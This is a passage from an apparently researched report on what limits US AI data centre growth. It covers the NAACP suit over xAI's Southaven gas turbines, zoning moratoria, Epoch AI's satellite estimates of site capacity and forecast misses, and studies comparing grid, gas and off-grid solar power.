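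In June 2026 the Justice Department asked to intervene in the case and have it dismissed, citing national security and the government's authority over enforcement. Judge Debra Brown let the government join but ruled on 19 October that it could not end a citizens' lawsuit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved plan, according to Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. She accepted that the state had told xAI otherwise, but said the state's view did not bind the court. The ruling removed xAI's main defence, but it neither decided whether the company had broken the law nor ordered xAI to stop running the turbines.

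The state's order and the court's ruling therefore conflict. In July, MDEQ and the company agreed that running the turbines without permits had not violated Mississippi's rules, and set a schedule for removing the turbines. If xAI kept to it, 58 turbines with an expected output of about 1.4 GW could still run at the start of December 2026. Sixteen of those, including all 14 with catalytic equipment, must stop by the end of the year. The other 42, which have weaker emissions controls, can run into 2027, with a final deadline of 14 July.

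A fine might not change the company's plans. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, so one violation lasting from 1 August 2025 to the October ruling would cost at most about $57 million. By comparison, the first phase of Project Blue, the data centre near Tucson, was a $3.6 billion investment. The fine could be much higher if the court counted several violations. An order to shut down the turbines would still be a greater threat to the company's plans.

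If Cleanview's national count of 4.9 GW of running plants includes Southaven, temporary turbines at that one site make up almost 30% of the total. A ruling in the case that these turbines need permits would then put a large part of the country's running on-site capacity in doubt. Such a ruling would also add months of permitting to the schedules of other developers who hoped to use trailer-mounted turbines, unless their state has a valid exemption.

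### Rezoning votes and moratoria

Local governments decide what developers may build on each piece of land. Where the zoning already permits data centres, a developer can build "by right", meaning officials check the plans against fixed rules and elected politicians don't vote. Elsewhere the developer needs a rezoning or a special permit, which usually involves public hearings and a vote. These give opponents a chance to stop the project or demand changes.

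A rezoning is an early but weak sign of a project, because it commits the developer to very little and often raises the value of the land even if nobody builds. Pima County rezoned the Project Blue site more than three years before the first phase is now due to finish.

A court can also cancel a rezoning long after the vote. In December 2023 Prince William County, Virginia, rezoned more than 2,000 acres for a group of data centres called the Digital Gateway. In August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not given proper public notice, and the developers appealed.

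Some local governments have stopped considering new data centres altogether. The most prominent is Loudoun County, which borders Prince William and has the world's largest concentration of data centres. In March 2025 its board of supervisors ended by-right approval, so each new data centre would need a hearing and a vote. In September 2026 the county voted to pause new applications.

A pause like this can reduce the future supply of data centres without any physical shortage, but its effect depends on how many projects already have approval. Suppose a county has approved 6 GW of data centres and its utility can connect 1 GW a year. A two-year pause would not delay any connections at first, because the utility would have six years of approved projects to connect. If the county had approved only 1 GW, the utility would run out of projects after a year and connections would stop. Northern Virginia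 is probably closer to the first case, since Dominion has warned its largest new customers of waits of up to seven years. The pause may matter more for data centres that would open in the 2030s.

Developers may also hurry to apply when they expect a moratorium. Applications then jump before the vote and fall to zero afterwards, even though companies want as many data centres as before. A fair comparison would need to cover at least a year before the vote and a year after it.

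Moratoria have very different causes. AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio because it was short of transmission capacity, which is a physical limit. The Texas governor halted approvals for an audit, and a county may pause applications because residents object to noise or officials want time to write new rules. A list of moratoria should therefore record who imposed each one, why, for how long and which projects were exempt. Readers need the reason to tell whether more power lines would help.

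### Counts of blocked and delayed projects

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, publishes the best-known count of local opposition to data centres in the United States. Its researchers search news reports, official records, petitions and social media for disputed projects, then classify each one as blocked or delayed. Between May 2024 and March 2025, they found $64 billion of affected projects, of which $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion was delayed. They counted another $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

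The rise suggests that opposition was spreading, but one or two very large projects can dominate a quarterly dollar total. Most of the first total came from projects that were only delayed and may still open. The number of recorded disputes will also rise if researchers look harder or newspapers cover the subject more.

Investment is a poor measure of lost computing capacity, because some companies announce the cost of the buildings alone and others include the chips. If a gigawatt of data centre costs $10 billion without chips and $50 billion with them, $64 billion could represent anything from 1.3 GW to 6.4 GW.

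Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news site Heatmap, used press reports, public records and company announcements to track cancelled data centre projects. It found that developers cancelled at least 25 American projects in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together, the projects would have needed at least 4.7 GW. This figure is more useful for comparison with power supply, and is almost as large as the 4.9 GW of on-site gas plants that Cleanview found running in 2026.

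Neither count shows that the opposition caused the outcome. A developer that couldn't find a customer or a grid connection may blame the neighbours when it withdraws, and a project that faces protests may fail for financial reasons. As with water refusals, the counts also omit developers who stayed away from the start. But a cancelled project may reappear a few miles away, so its capacity is not necessarily lost to the country.

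A count also depends on when it is made. Project Blue would have looked blocked in August 2025, but by December 2026 it would have looked only delayed. To measure how much capacity local decisions remove, researchers would need to follow each project for several years after the vote, including any replacement the same developer builds elsewhere.

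## Satellite images and site records of what has been built

Satellite images show the outside of what developers have built, while queues, order books and permits record what they have asked for, paid for or received permission to build. The most detailed public source is a database by Epoch AI, which covered 99 AI data centres by early December 2026. Epoch combines images with permits and company statements to estimate how much computing capacity each site has in operation. It also publishes its reasoning and forecasts, so anyone can check them later.

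### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story or someone else's database. If it knows only the county, it searches images for freshly cleared land. It found an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, this way, then confirmed the owner by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

From above, a data centre can look much like a warehouse, so Epoch looks for cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. It also warns that the signs differ between countries. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the substation may be indoors because of the heat.

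Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites arrive about every three days. They are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, although clouds can hide a site. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less, which Epoch has to buy. More than two years after construction began on Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, Epoch had only five high-resolution images of it. The date a building started running is therefore often a guess between the dates of two images.

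Permits can fill some of the gaps. An air permit for backup generators usually lists their number and size, and their total capacity is often close to the site's peak demand. Backup capacity is becoming a less reliable guide to demand at the largest AI sites, some of which have much less backup. Permit files may also contain blueprints that show how many more buildings the developer plans.

### From cooling units to computing capacity

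Since a cooling system has to remove the computers' heat, its size indicates how much power they can use. Epoch AI makes the estimate in several steps:

1. It identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and their fans.
2. It estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model it built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. It adds up the units and divides by a "cooling overhead", because they also remove heat from power supplies and lights:

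   IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

4. It works out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time, assuming that chips start work about three months after their sale. It then calculates how many the site could run:

   number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The 1.74 covers the rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment.
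5. It converts the result into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance.

A hypothetical site with 100 MW of IT power could run about 57,500 chips rated at 1 kW each. If each chip were 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the site would have about 144,000 H100-equivalents.

When a company discloses its number of chips, Epoch can work from that number instead, which it considers more reliable. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* does this for the Memphis data centre that xAI, now part of SpaceX, powers from Southaven. SpaceX's share-sale filing describes a first group of about 110,000 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch assumed this figure covered only the servers and multiplied it by 1.14 to include other computing equipment, giving 239 MW of IT power.

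Estimates based on cooling equipment were similar. Epoch counted 121 chillers in September 2025, a month before it thinks this group started running, and estimated that they could support about 200 MW. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that rebuilt PJM's planning model, had counted 119 in August and reached the same estimate, which is about 16% below the figure from the filing.

### Errors and missing sites

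Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 237 MW, that means a range of 169 to 332 MW, with about a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside it.

The cooling model could in principle be off by a factor of two, because the heat a unit removes depends on how its owner runs it. The model's results were 77% to 118% of other estimates for the same sites, and almost exactly matched the true cooling capacity in the two cases where Epoch knew it. But Epoch had adjusted the model using some of this data, so these checks are weaker than a test on new sites would be.

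Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once estimated 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove more heat. It noticed the error because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Amazon's New Carlisle site has these buildings, so Epoch has to use generator permits and company statements there.

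On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of its sites are in the United States, and it generally omits American sites that will have less than about 100 MW of IT power when complete. It also omits sites where construction has not started.

### Google's data centre in Omaha

A permit supports Epoch's estimate of the cooling capacity of one building at Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, though another part of Epoch's estimate for the campus has little evidence behind it. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model put the towers' total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The permit gives the water flow through them as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the standard industry conversion.

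This close match tests only the estimate of heat removal. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, so the seven towers could remove more than twice the heat that the computers produce. Google may have installed spare towers for maintenance and hot days. Applying the formula to these towers with an overhead of 1.2 would have given 175 MW.

| Building | Began running | Evidence | IT power of the campus | H100-equivalents |
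|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | Roof finished for 6 months | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | Roof finished for 8 months, cooling towers just completed | 158 MW | 88,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | Little construction work left in mid-May | 237 MW | 199,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | Cleared land, and the time building 3 took | 316 MW | 503,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | Cleared land, and an assumed 6-month gap | 395 MW | 904,000 |

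The current estimate is 237 MW and the projection is 395 MW. The additional 158 MW depends on two buildings whose sites were still empty in May 2026. Epoch expects them because Google has cleared enough space.

The projected computing capacity is even less certain. It grows 4.5-fold while power grows by two-thirds, because Epoch assumes that chips in the last building will do ten times as much computing per unit of electricity as those in the first. If Google filled the new buildings with older chips, the computing estimate could be far too high even if the power estimate were right.

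### The five one-gigawatt forecasts

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American sites to reach 1 GW of total site power during 2026. Epoch's database now gives IT power, so the table below converts it to total power. The conversion uses Epoch's ratio of 1.2 for the Amazon and Meta sites, Epoch's specific estimate for Abilene, and both 1.2 and 1.4 for each of the other two sites.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power in the site's latest entry | Total power | When it reached 1 GW, by Epoch's later estimates |
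|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February 2026 | 946 MW | 1,135–1,324 MW | June 2026 |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | 636 MW | 763–890 MW | Not expected |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 471 MW | 565 MW | July 2027 (projected) |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1,176 MW | November 2026 |

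All five of Epoch's forecasts for when sites would reach 1 GW were too early. Three sites reached it two to four months late, and the other two had not reached it by December. Judging Epoch's forecasts by its own later estimates is partly circular, but some outside evidence supports the result. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also found, from its own satellite analysis, that New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March. Oracle said in September that it had delivered 618 MW at Abilene, which confirms that the campus missed its forecast date of July.

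The causes of delays differ by site. At New Carlisle, five buildings still had unfinished generators in a February image, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. No source explains this delay, which was short.

Colossus 2 was short of cooling in January 2026. Elon Musk presented it as a 1 GW site that month, but Epoch found only about 350 MW of cooling and moved its forecast for the site to May, according to 3DTested's copy of a Tom's Hardware article. The owner kept adding cooling until June. Electricity was probably not the main problem, since Mississippi's records show about 505 MW of temporary turbines at Southaven in early January, when Epoch estimates that the data centre was running 239 MW of IT power.

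Microsoft's Fayetteville campus, near Atlanta, turned out smaller than Epoch AI had expected. Epoch's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the last two buildings it counts to June and projects no further growth. It leaves out two more buildings under construction because Epoch doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them. If Microsoft does, the campus could still pass 1 GW.

Meta's Prometheus site is the clearest case of a delay caused by a lack of power. Meta put some of its computers in large weatherproof tents, with a separate gas plant for each group. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* reports that 12 tents looked complete at the end of August, but their gas plants were not ready. Part of the gap from the forecast is unrelated to construction. Epoch AI had assumed that five buildings and a tent were for AI, but it removed them from the site's total in April 2026 after an industry expert said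 they were not.

At Abilene, the later buildings fell behind schedule. Cleanview also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that power and cooling problems took the campus offline for days at a time during its first winter. These outages affected buildings that were already running, so they don't necessarily explain the delays.

Cleanview claims that New Carlisle had five times Abilene's capacity in March. It seems to have compared the total power of one site with the IT power of the other. On Epoch's figures, the ratio was about 4.4 for IT power and 3.7 for total power.

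The five forecasts were more accurate in total than individually. If all had come true, the sites would have had at least 5 GW in total by the end of July. Epoch later estimated the total at 4.0 to 4.3 GW for that date and more than 5 GW by December. Sites that grew past 1 GW made up for those that fell short.

### World totals and the growth of the largest site

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW of electricity, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch based this figure on chip sales rather than satellite images. It took the number of chips that the five largest manufacturers had sold, multiplied it by each chip's rated power, and multiplied the result by 2.5 to account for everything else in a data centre. The 30 GW therefore includes chips that were still in boxes or waiting for a building, and assumes that every chip runs at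 full power.

The total also depends on the multiplier. With the ratios Epoch uses for the largest cloud companies' sites, the multiplier would be about 2.1 (1.74 × 1.2), and the total would fall to 25 GW.

The database's newer figure covers only its 99 sites, which had 15.7 GW of IT power capacity and 20.4 GW of total power capacity in early December 2026. Epoch AI says data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, which would be 12 to 16 GW for these sites. Dividing the 20.4 GW by the database's 46% coverage gives a very rough world total of 44 GW, with a range of 26 to 68 GW from the uncertainty in the coverage alone. The true total is probably above 44 GW, because the 46% refers to computing capacity and the missing sites are likely to have older chips, which need more electricity for the same work.

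Epoch's database covered 13 sites in November 2025 and 86 in September 2026. Much of the increase came from adding data centres that already existed, so comparing the database's totals from different dates would overstate growth.

Even the "current" figure for one site can rise without a new observation. In October, Epoch projected that Prometheus would grow from 471 to 676 MW on 30 November, when its gas plants were due to be fully running. In its December total, Epoch listed the site at 676 MW, possibly only because that date had passed. The figure for Colossus 2 also rose, from 946 to 1,246 MW, but Epoch's earlier projection had no matching step, so Epoch had presumably seen new evidence.

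Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every 10 months (about 2.3 times a year), and the record for computing capacity every 7 months (about 3.3 times a year). Computing capacity grows faster because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

The latest data fit the 7-month rate. Epoch AI puts the September 2024 record at about 100,000 H100-equivalents, at Colossus 1. By December 2026, Colossus 2 had 1,475,000, a doubling every 7 months. The trend is good evidence that a few companies can still get very large amounts of power in one place. It doesn't show how fast the world's total is growing, because the record would also rise if companies put more of their chips into fewer sites.

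### Other trackers and the argument over delays

The Federation of American Scientists applied similar methods to Colossus 1 in Memphis and to a data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. In both cases it found mismatches between the companies' announcements and the images. It concluded that images are useful for checking such claims, including under a future international agreement on AI. The study's author had worked on Epoch's database, so the study and the database are not fully independent.

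SemiAnalysis sells access to its tracker, so outsiders can't check it in the same way. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) say in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the firm reviews each site dozens of times a year, using local filings and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images. The two trackers don't always agree. Epoch found that New Carlisle was the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

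Knuhtsen and colleagues were responding to a popular claim from Sightline Climate, a data company, that half of the data centres due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported Sightline's finding that up to 11 GW of capacity due that year had no signs of construction. A later version of the claim was that only 5 GW of the 12 GW due in the United States was under construction.

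Knuhtsen and colleagues object that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, and that much of the "delayed" capacity was never going to open in 2026. One developer had announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due that year, but satellite images showed no work on the site. An unrealistic announcement like this is weak evidence of whether power or equipment is scarce.

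The firm adds that its forecast of how much capacity the largest cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. A stable forecast can still be wrong, and the test will be how much of that capacity is running at the end of the year.

A white paper from the Oxford Smith School and the financial services firm Marex estimated that up to 50% of planned AI data centres were behind schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports an estimate, based on satellite data from the company SynMax, that about 40% of American projects due in 2026 risked finishing more than three months late. The companies involved denied it.

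SynMax has also projected that 2026 would end at least 4 GW short of a 22.6 GW target, a shortfall of about 18%. This figure and the 40% can both be right, because a project can be late without reducing capacity at the end of the year. Colossus 2 and Abilene, for example, each reached 1 GW about four months later than Epoch had forecast, but still in 2026. The 18% is therefore the better guide to how much less capacity there will be, and the 40% is the better guide to how reliable developers' dates are.

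### What an image cannot show

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because they reveal little about the number and type of chips or their electricity use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the images don't show the chips but thinks the buildings and cooling equipment still allow a rough estimate of capacity.

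A building can also look finished for months before it runs. At Abilene, the third and fourth buildings looked complete in March 2026, but an Oracle statement a month later implied that only the first two were operating. Epoch AI had noticed fewer cars parked beside the newer buildings, a weak sign that they were not yet in full use.

Infrared images are better at showing whether power is flowing, because working computers give off heat. SynMax flew a thermal drone over a 50 MW building that was due to start in October 2025. All the rooftop cooling was in place, but the equipment was uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building had no power.

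Epoch used the same method at Prometheus. On 31 August 2026, infrared video of one gas plant suggested that about 139 MW of its 200 MW of turbines, or 69%, was running. Four of the six tents the plant supplies, or 67%, had warm roof vents. The close match is good evidence that those four tents were working and the other two were not.

It is usually harder to find out why a building stands idle. The reason was visible at Prometheus only because the tents have their own gas plants, and drone images could show that the turbines were off. If the site had been waiting for a distant transmission line, a delivery of chips or a customer, the tents would have looked the same. Images also can't show when a working site breaks down, as Abilene reportedly did in its first winter.

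### Build times and early warnings

Epoch's range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW included sites that had not yet reached 1 GW. Epoch later estimated about 15 months for Colossus 2, 25 months for New Carlisle and 29 months for Abilene. xAI had projected 12 months for Colossus 2, which had a head start because xAI bought an existing warehouse. Prometheus would take more than five years to reach 1 GW, counting from the first land clearing in 2022, although Meta did not begin the site as a 1 GW AI campus.

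Chillers appear late in a project, so much of the capacity that opened in 2026 reflects how easy it was to get power in 2023 or 2024. If grid connections became much faster in 2027, satellite images might show little difference until 2028 or later. Images can confirm that a limit has loosened, but queues, contracts and delivery dates should change first.

Satellite images are better evidence that a site will open late than that a finished building will open on time. A building without chillers can't open within a few weeks. In October 2025, SemiAnalysis saw several buildings without chillers at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, and concluded that the company would miss its target of 250 MW by the end of the year.

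Documents usually matter more than images for dates further ahead. In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power at Oracle's Stargate campus in New Mexico to 2029, because the state had refused to let the campus's gas pipeline cross public land and a federal review was likely to be slow. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still projected in November that the campus would be complete in 2028, with 1,750 MW of IT power. Progress on the buildings can't show which date is more likely if the site has no gas.

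The time from finishing a building's roof to starting operations could be an early sign of whether power limits are loosening. Epoch assumes 150 days (about 5 months) by default, but it estimates 6 and 8 months for the first two buildings at Omaha, more than 7 for some at New Carlisle and about 8 for the fourth at Abilene. If this gap grew across many sites even though chips and cooling equipment arrived on time, power would be the most likely cause. If power became easier to get, finished buildings like the Prometheus tents would start operating sooner, and the gap would shrink before total capacity grew much.

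## Studies of whether electricity is what limits AI growth

Queues, order books and permits show how hard it is to get power, but not whether power is what limits AI growth. Computing capacity also depends on chips, money and workers, and researchers disagree about which of the four runs short first.

Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from a Stanford laboratory, treats the problem as a minimum:

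usable capacity = min(power available, power the chips can use)

A country with 10 GW of power and enough chips to use 7 GW can run only 7 GW of computers, so another gigawatt of power would add nothing. National totals can mislead, though, because the power and the chips may belong to different companies. Suppose one company has 2 GW of power and chips for 1 GW, while another has 1 GW of power and chips for 2 GW. Together they have 3 GW of power and chips for 3 GW, but they can run only 2 GW because the first company is short of chips and the second is short of power.

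### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run, in which a model learns from data, could be in 2030. It measured size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run takes, and examined four possible limits.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Power, using data centres across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 GW for one run |
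| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (small pieces of text or other data) |
| Delays inside the computers | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | Steps that must happen one after another |

Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, and that power was the most likely to be the first limit reached, followed by chips. This order was a judgement, because the estimated ranges for the limits overlap so much.

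Such a run would involve 5,000 times the computation of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW. Epoch expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. The power needed would therefore grow about 200-fold (5,000 ÷ 24), to about 6 GW. Epoch projected 30 GW for all American AI data centres in 2030 and assumed that the largest company could devote 26% of it, or about 8 GW, to one run.

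Epoch's projection of 30 GW now looks far too low. If two-thirds of the world's roughly 44 GW is in the United States, the country had about 30 GW by December 2026, more than three years early. Epoch based its projection on utilities' and analysts' growth forecasts at the time, and called the result conservative. Developers then found power faster than forecast, which is some evidence that power is not a hard limit.

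Estimates for single training runs have changed less. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch, again found that training would need much more power. According to Latitude Media's summary, a large run would need 100 to 150 MW in 2025 and more than 4 GW by 2030. At that rate, power demand per run would double every year, slightly slower than the historical growth of 2.2 times a year.

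### The case that power is a weaker limit

In a December 2025 essay, Epoch researchers Ho, Edelman, You and Denain argued that power is less of a bottleneck for AI in America than people think, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A later Epoch guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), gives the main reasons for this view. Energy is cheap compared with hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. They can also get it from sources other than an ordinary grid connection, including gas turbines, solar panels with batteries, and spare grid capacity outside peak hours.

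Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt of data centre at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. At an assumed 8 cents per kWh, running 1 GW costs about $0.7 billion a year, or $3.5 billion over five years, which is 7% of $50 billion. If the price of electricity doubled, the total cost over five years would rise by less than 7%, so a company with profitable uses for the chips would have little reason to stop building.

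New power plants cost more than electricity at grid prices. In 2024, Epoch estimated that the infrastructure to power a large training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. It also thought a rapid expansion of gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision to build.

Data centres' willingness to pay high prices gets them power sooner only if someone can sell it sooner. Paying more works fairly well for turbines, because data centres account for only about a third of expected demand and could outbid many other buyers even if factories did not increase production. It does less to speed up a transmission line, whose schedule depends on studies, permits and construction.

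Ostrovsky cites xAI as an example of fast construction because it used gas turbines to open a 140 MW data centre in 122 days. But this appears to be the Memphis site where the NAACP alleges that xAI ran turbines without air permits, so other developers can't count on the same schedule. Ostrovsky concludes that American electricity supply will "probably" keep up with demand, even though AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030. All of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

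### Off-grid power and the value of an earlier start

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of cost and speed. It models a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and a peak demand of about 131 MW at each of 4,317 US locations. Each power supply option had to meet the site's full demand in at least 99% of hours.

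| Option | Time until it runs | Cost per kWh, before counting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, direct current | 2 years | $0.27 in West Texas |
| Solar and batteries, alternating current | 2 years | $0.33 in West Texas |
| Gas plant with diesel backup | 4 years, or 3 in a faster case | $0.25–0.30 for 10–20 MW plants; much less for large ones |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state | $0.055 in Houston, $0.185 in south-eastern California |

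The direct-current design is cheaper because solar panels, batteries and chips all use direct current. The grid uses alternating current, and every conversion between the two wastes energy and needs equipment. Avoiding these conversions saved an average of 9 cents per kWh, or 18%.

The cost of the solar options depends mainly on the worst few days of the year, because the batteries have to power the site through the longest cloudy spell. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get almost the same sunlight over a year, but the cost is $0.21 per kWh in Colorado and $0.61 in California.

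On these figures the grid is usually the cheapest option. Newkirk and colleagues then add the value of the computing that a company loses while it waits:

speed-adjusted cost = (energy costs + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

They value an hour of one chip at $2.40, the price of renting an H100, and discount future costs and electricity by 7% a year.

Their West Texas solar cost and Houston grid price can be used to compare waiting for a grid connection with paying more for off-grid solar. A year of waiting leaves 100,000 chips idle for 8,760 hours, which costs $2.1 billion at $2.40 per chip per hour. Off-grid solar costs 21.5 cents more per kWh than the grid. The site uses about 0.92 billion kWh a year, assuming that cooling and losses add 15% to the computers' average demand, so solar adds about $200 million a year. Over 25 years, that extra cost has a present value of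 about $2.3 billion.

If the grid connection arrives one year after the solar plant would have been ready, the company loses computing worth about $2.0 billion. This is slightly less than the extra cost of solar, so the grid is the better choice by a narrow margin. If the connection arrives three years after the solar plant would have been ready, the loss is about $5.7 billion and solar is better by a wide margin. This fits the study's results for East Texas, where a three-year wait for a grid connection and cheap electricity make the grid the better choice.

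Across the country, direct-current solar had the lowest speed-adjusted cost in 85% of places and the grid in the other 15%. If a gas plant could be ready in three years instead of four, solar would have the lowest speed-adjusted cost in about 55% of places, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

The weakest assumption is that a delay costs the full $2.40 per chip-hour. That is reasonable for chips already sitting in a warehouse, but a developer who expects a long wait can order the chips later or use them elsewhere, and lose only the profit. If the chips and building account for $1.80 of the $2.40, the delay costs $0.60 per chip-hour. In half the places studied, solar is the better choice only if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61, so at $0.60 the grid would be better in most places. However, Newkirk and colleagues consider $2.40 a minimum for leading AI companies, which may earn more than the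 rental price by running their own models.

Their figures for grid waits come from power plants waiting to connect, because no comparable national data exist for data centres. They also leave out the cost of grid upgrades, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is, and assume that developers can get enough land without delay. A 1 GW campus would need about eight times as much land as the modelled site. Some of the direct-current equipment isn't yet on the market.

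The comparison omits several options that developers use, including fuel cells, piston engines and rented turbines on trailers. The first turbines reached xAI's Southaven site within weeks, far sooner than the three or four years that a gas plant takes in the model. Announcements of on-site gas plants also suggest that many developers rank the options differently from the model.

Despite these weaknesses, the study suggests that a seven-year wait for the grid need not delay a company by seven years. The company could build its own solar plant in two years, about as long as a large data centre takes to build, but this would add to its costs. At 27 cents per kWh, five years of electricity for 1 GW would cost about $12 billion, or 24% of Huang's $50 billion. A company might pay that to run its best chips but not older ones.

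### Pausing work at peak times

Off-grid sites with 99% availability would lose some computing, but Newkirk and colleagues found that no location justified paying for 99.9%. A company that accepts 99% availability could also accept occasional cuts in grid power. Researchers at Duke University estimated how much more demand the existing grid could serve with such cuts, and the Council on Foreign Relations summarised their result as roughly 100 GW that could connect soon without new power plants or lines. Ostrovsky gives 76 GW if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, and Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* gives 76 to 126 GW for users that can pause for a few hours at a time.

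These percentages would usually mean partial cuts spread over many hours rather than a few hours of complete shutdown. In a region whose power plants can serve 100 GW, for example, existing demand might exceed 90 GW for 80 hours a year, by an average of 3 GW. New data centres using 10 GW would then have to cut their use by an average of 3 GW during those 80 hours, or 240 GWh in total. That is about 0.27% of the 87,600 GWh they would use in a year without cuts.

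Losing 0.25% of the computing at Newkirk and colleagues' model site would cost the operator about $5 million a year, while starting one year earlier would be worth up to $2.1 billion. But Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

A region can have spare generating capacity while the lines to a particular site are full, so a national total of 76 GW doesn't show that any given data centre can connect. The spare capacity also shrinks as data centres use it. Each new group fills more of the hours of low demand, so the next group has to accept deeper or longer cuts to its power use.

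Another difficulty is that some computing work is hard to pause. Goldman Sachs considers AI work easier to pause than ordinary cloud services. Operators can save a training run's progress and resume later, but a chatbot user waiting for an answer will notice a pause of several hours. The operator could instead send the request to another region. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* (2026) covers a proposal of this kind from the US energy secretary's advisory board and explains why data centres would still need firm power.

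To move 100 MW of work from Virginia to Oregon, a company also needs 100 MW of chips in Oregon that are idle or doing something less urgent. Buying extra chips for a few hours of use a year would cost far more than the electricity, so moving work is cheap only when chips are plentiful.

SemiAnalysis finds that spare capacity on the US grid is already close to zero and will be negative by 2027. It counts the capacity left after the grid has met its highest demand and required reserves, which is what a data centre needs if its operator insists on full power at every hour. The Duke estimate of 76 GW assumes instead that new users use less power when demand on the grid is highest. Most of the difference between the two figures therefore depends on whether operators and utilities will agree to such cuts, and few utilities offer these terms.

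### Evidence that power does hold projects back

Some of the strongest evidence comes from companies that have chips but can't use them. According to the newsletter ruima, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the bottleneck is electricity and energised data centres rather than the number of chips on order. Microsoft knows its own stock of chips better than any outsider does, but an energised data centre also requires a finished building, so the remark doesn't separate a shortage of power from slow construction. At Abilene the substations were ready before the buildings, while at Meta's Prometheus site the buildings were ready before the gas plants.

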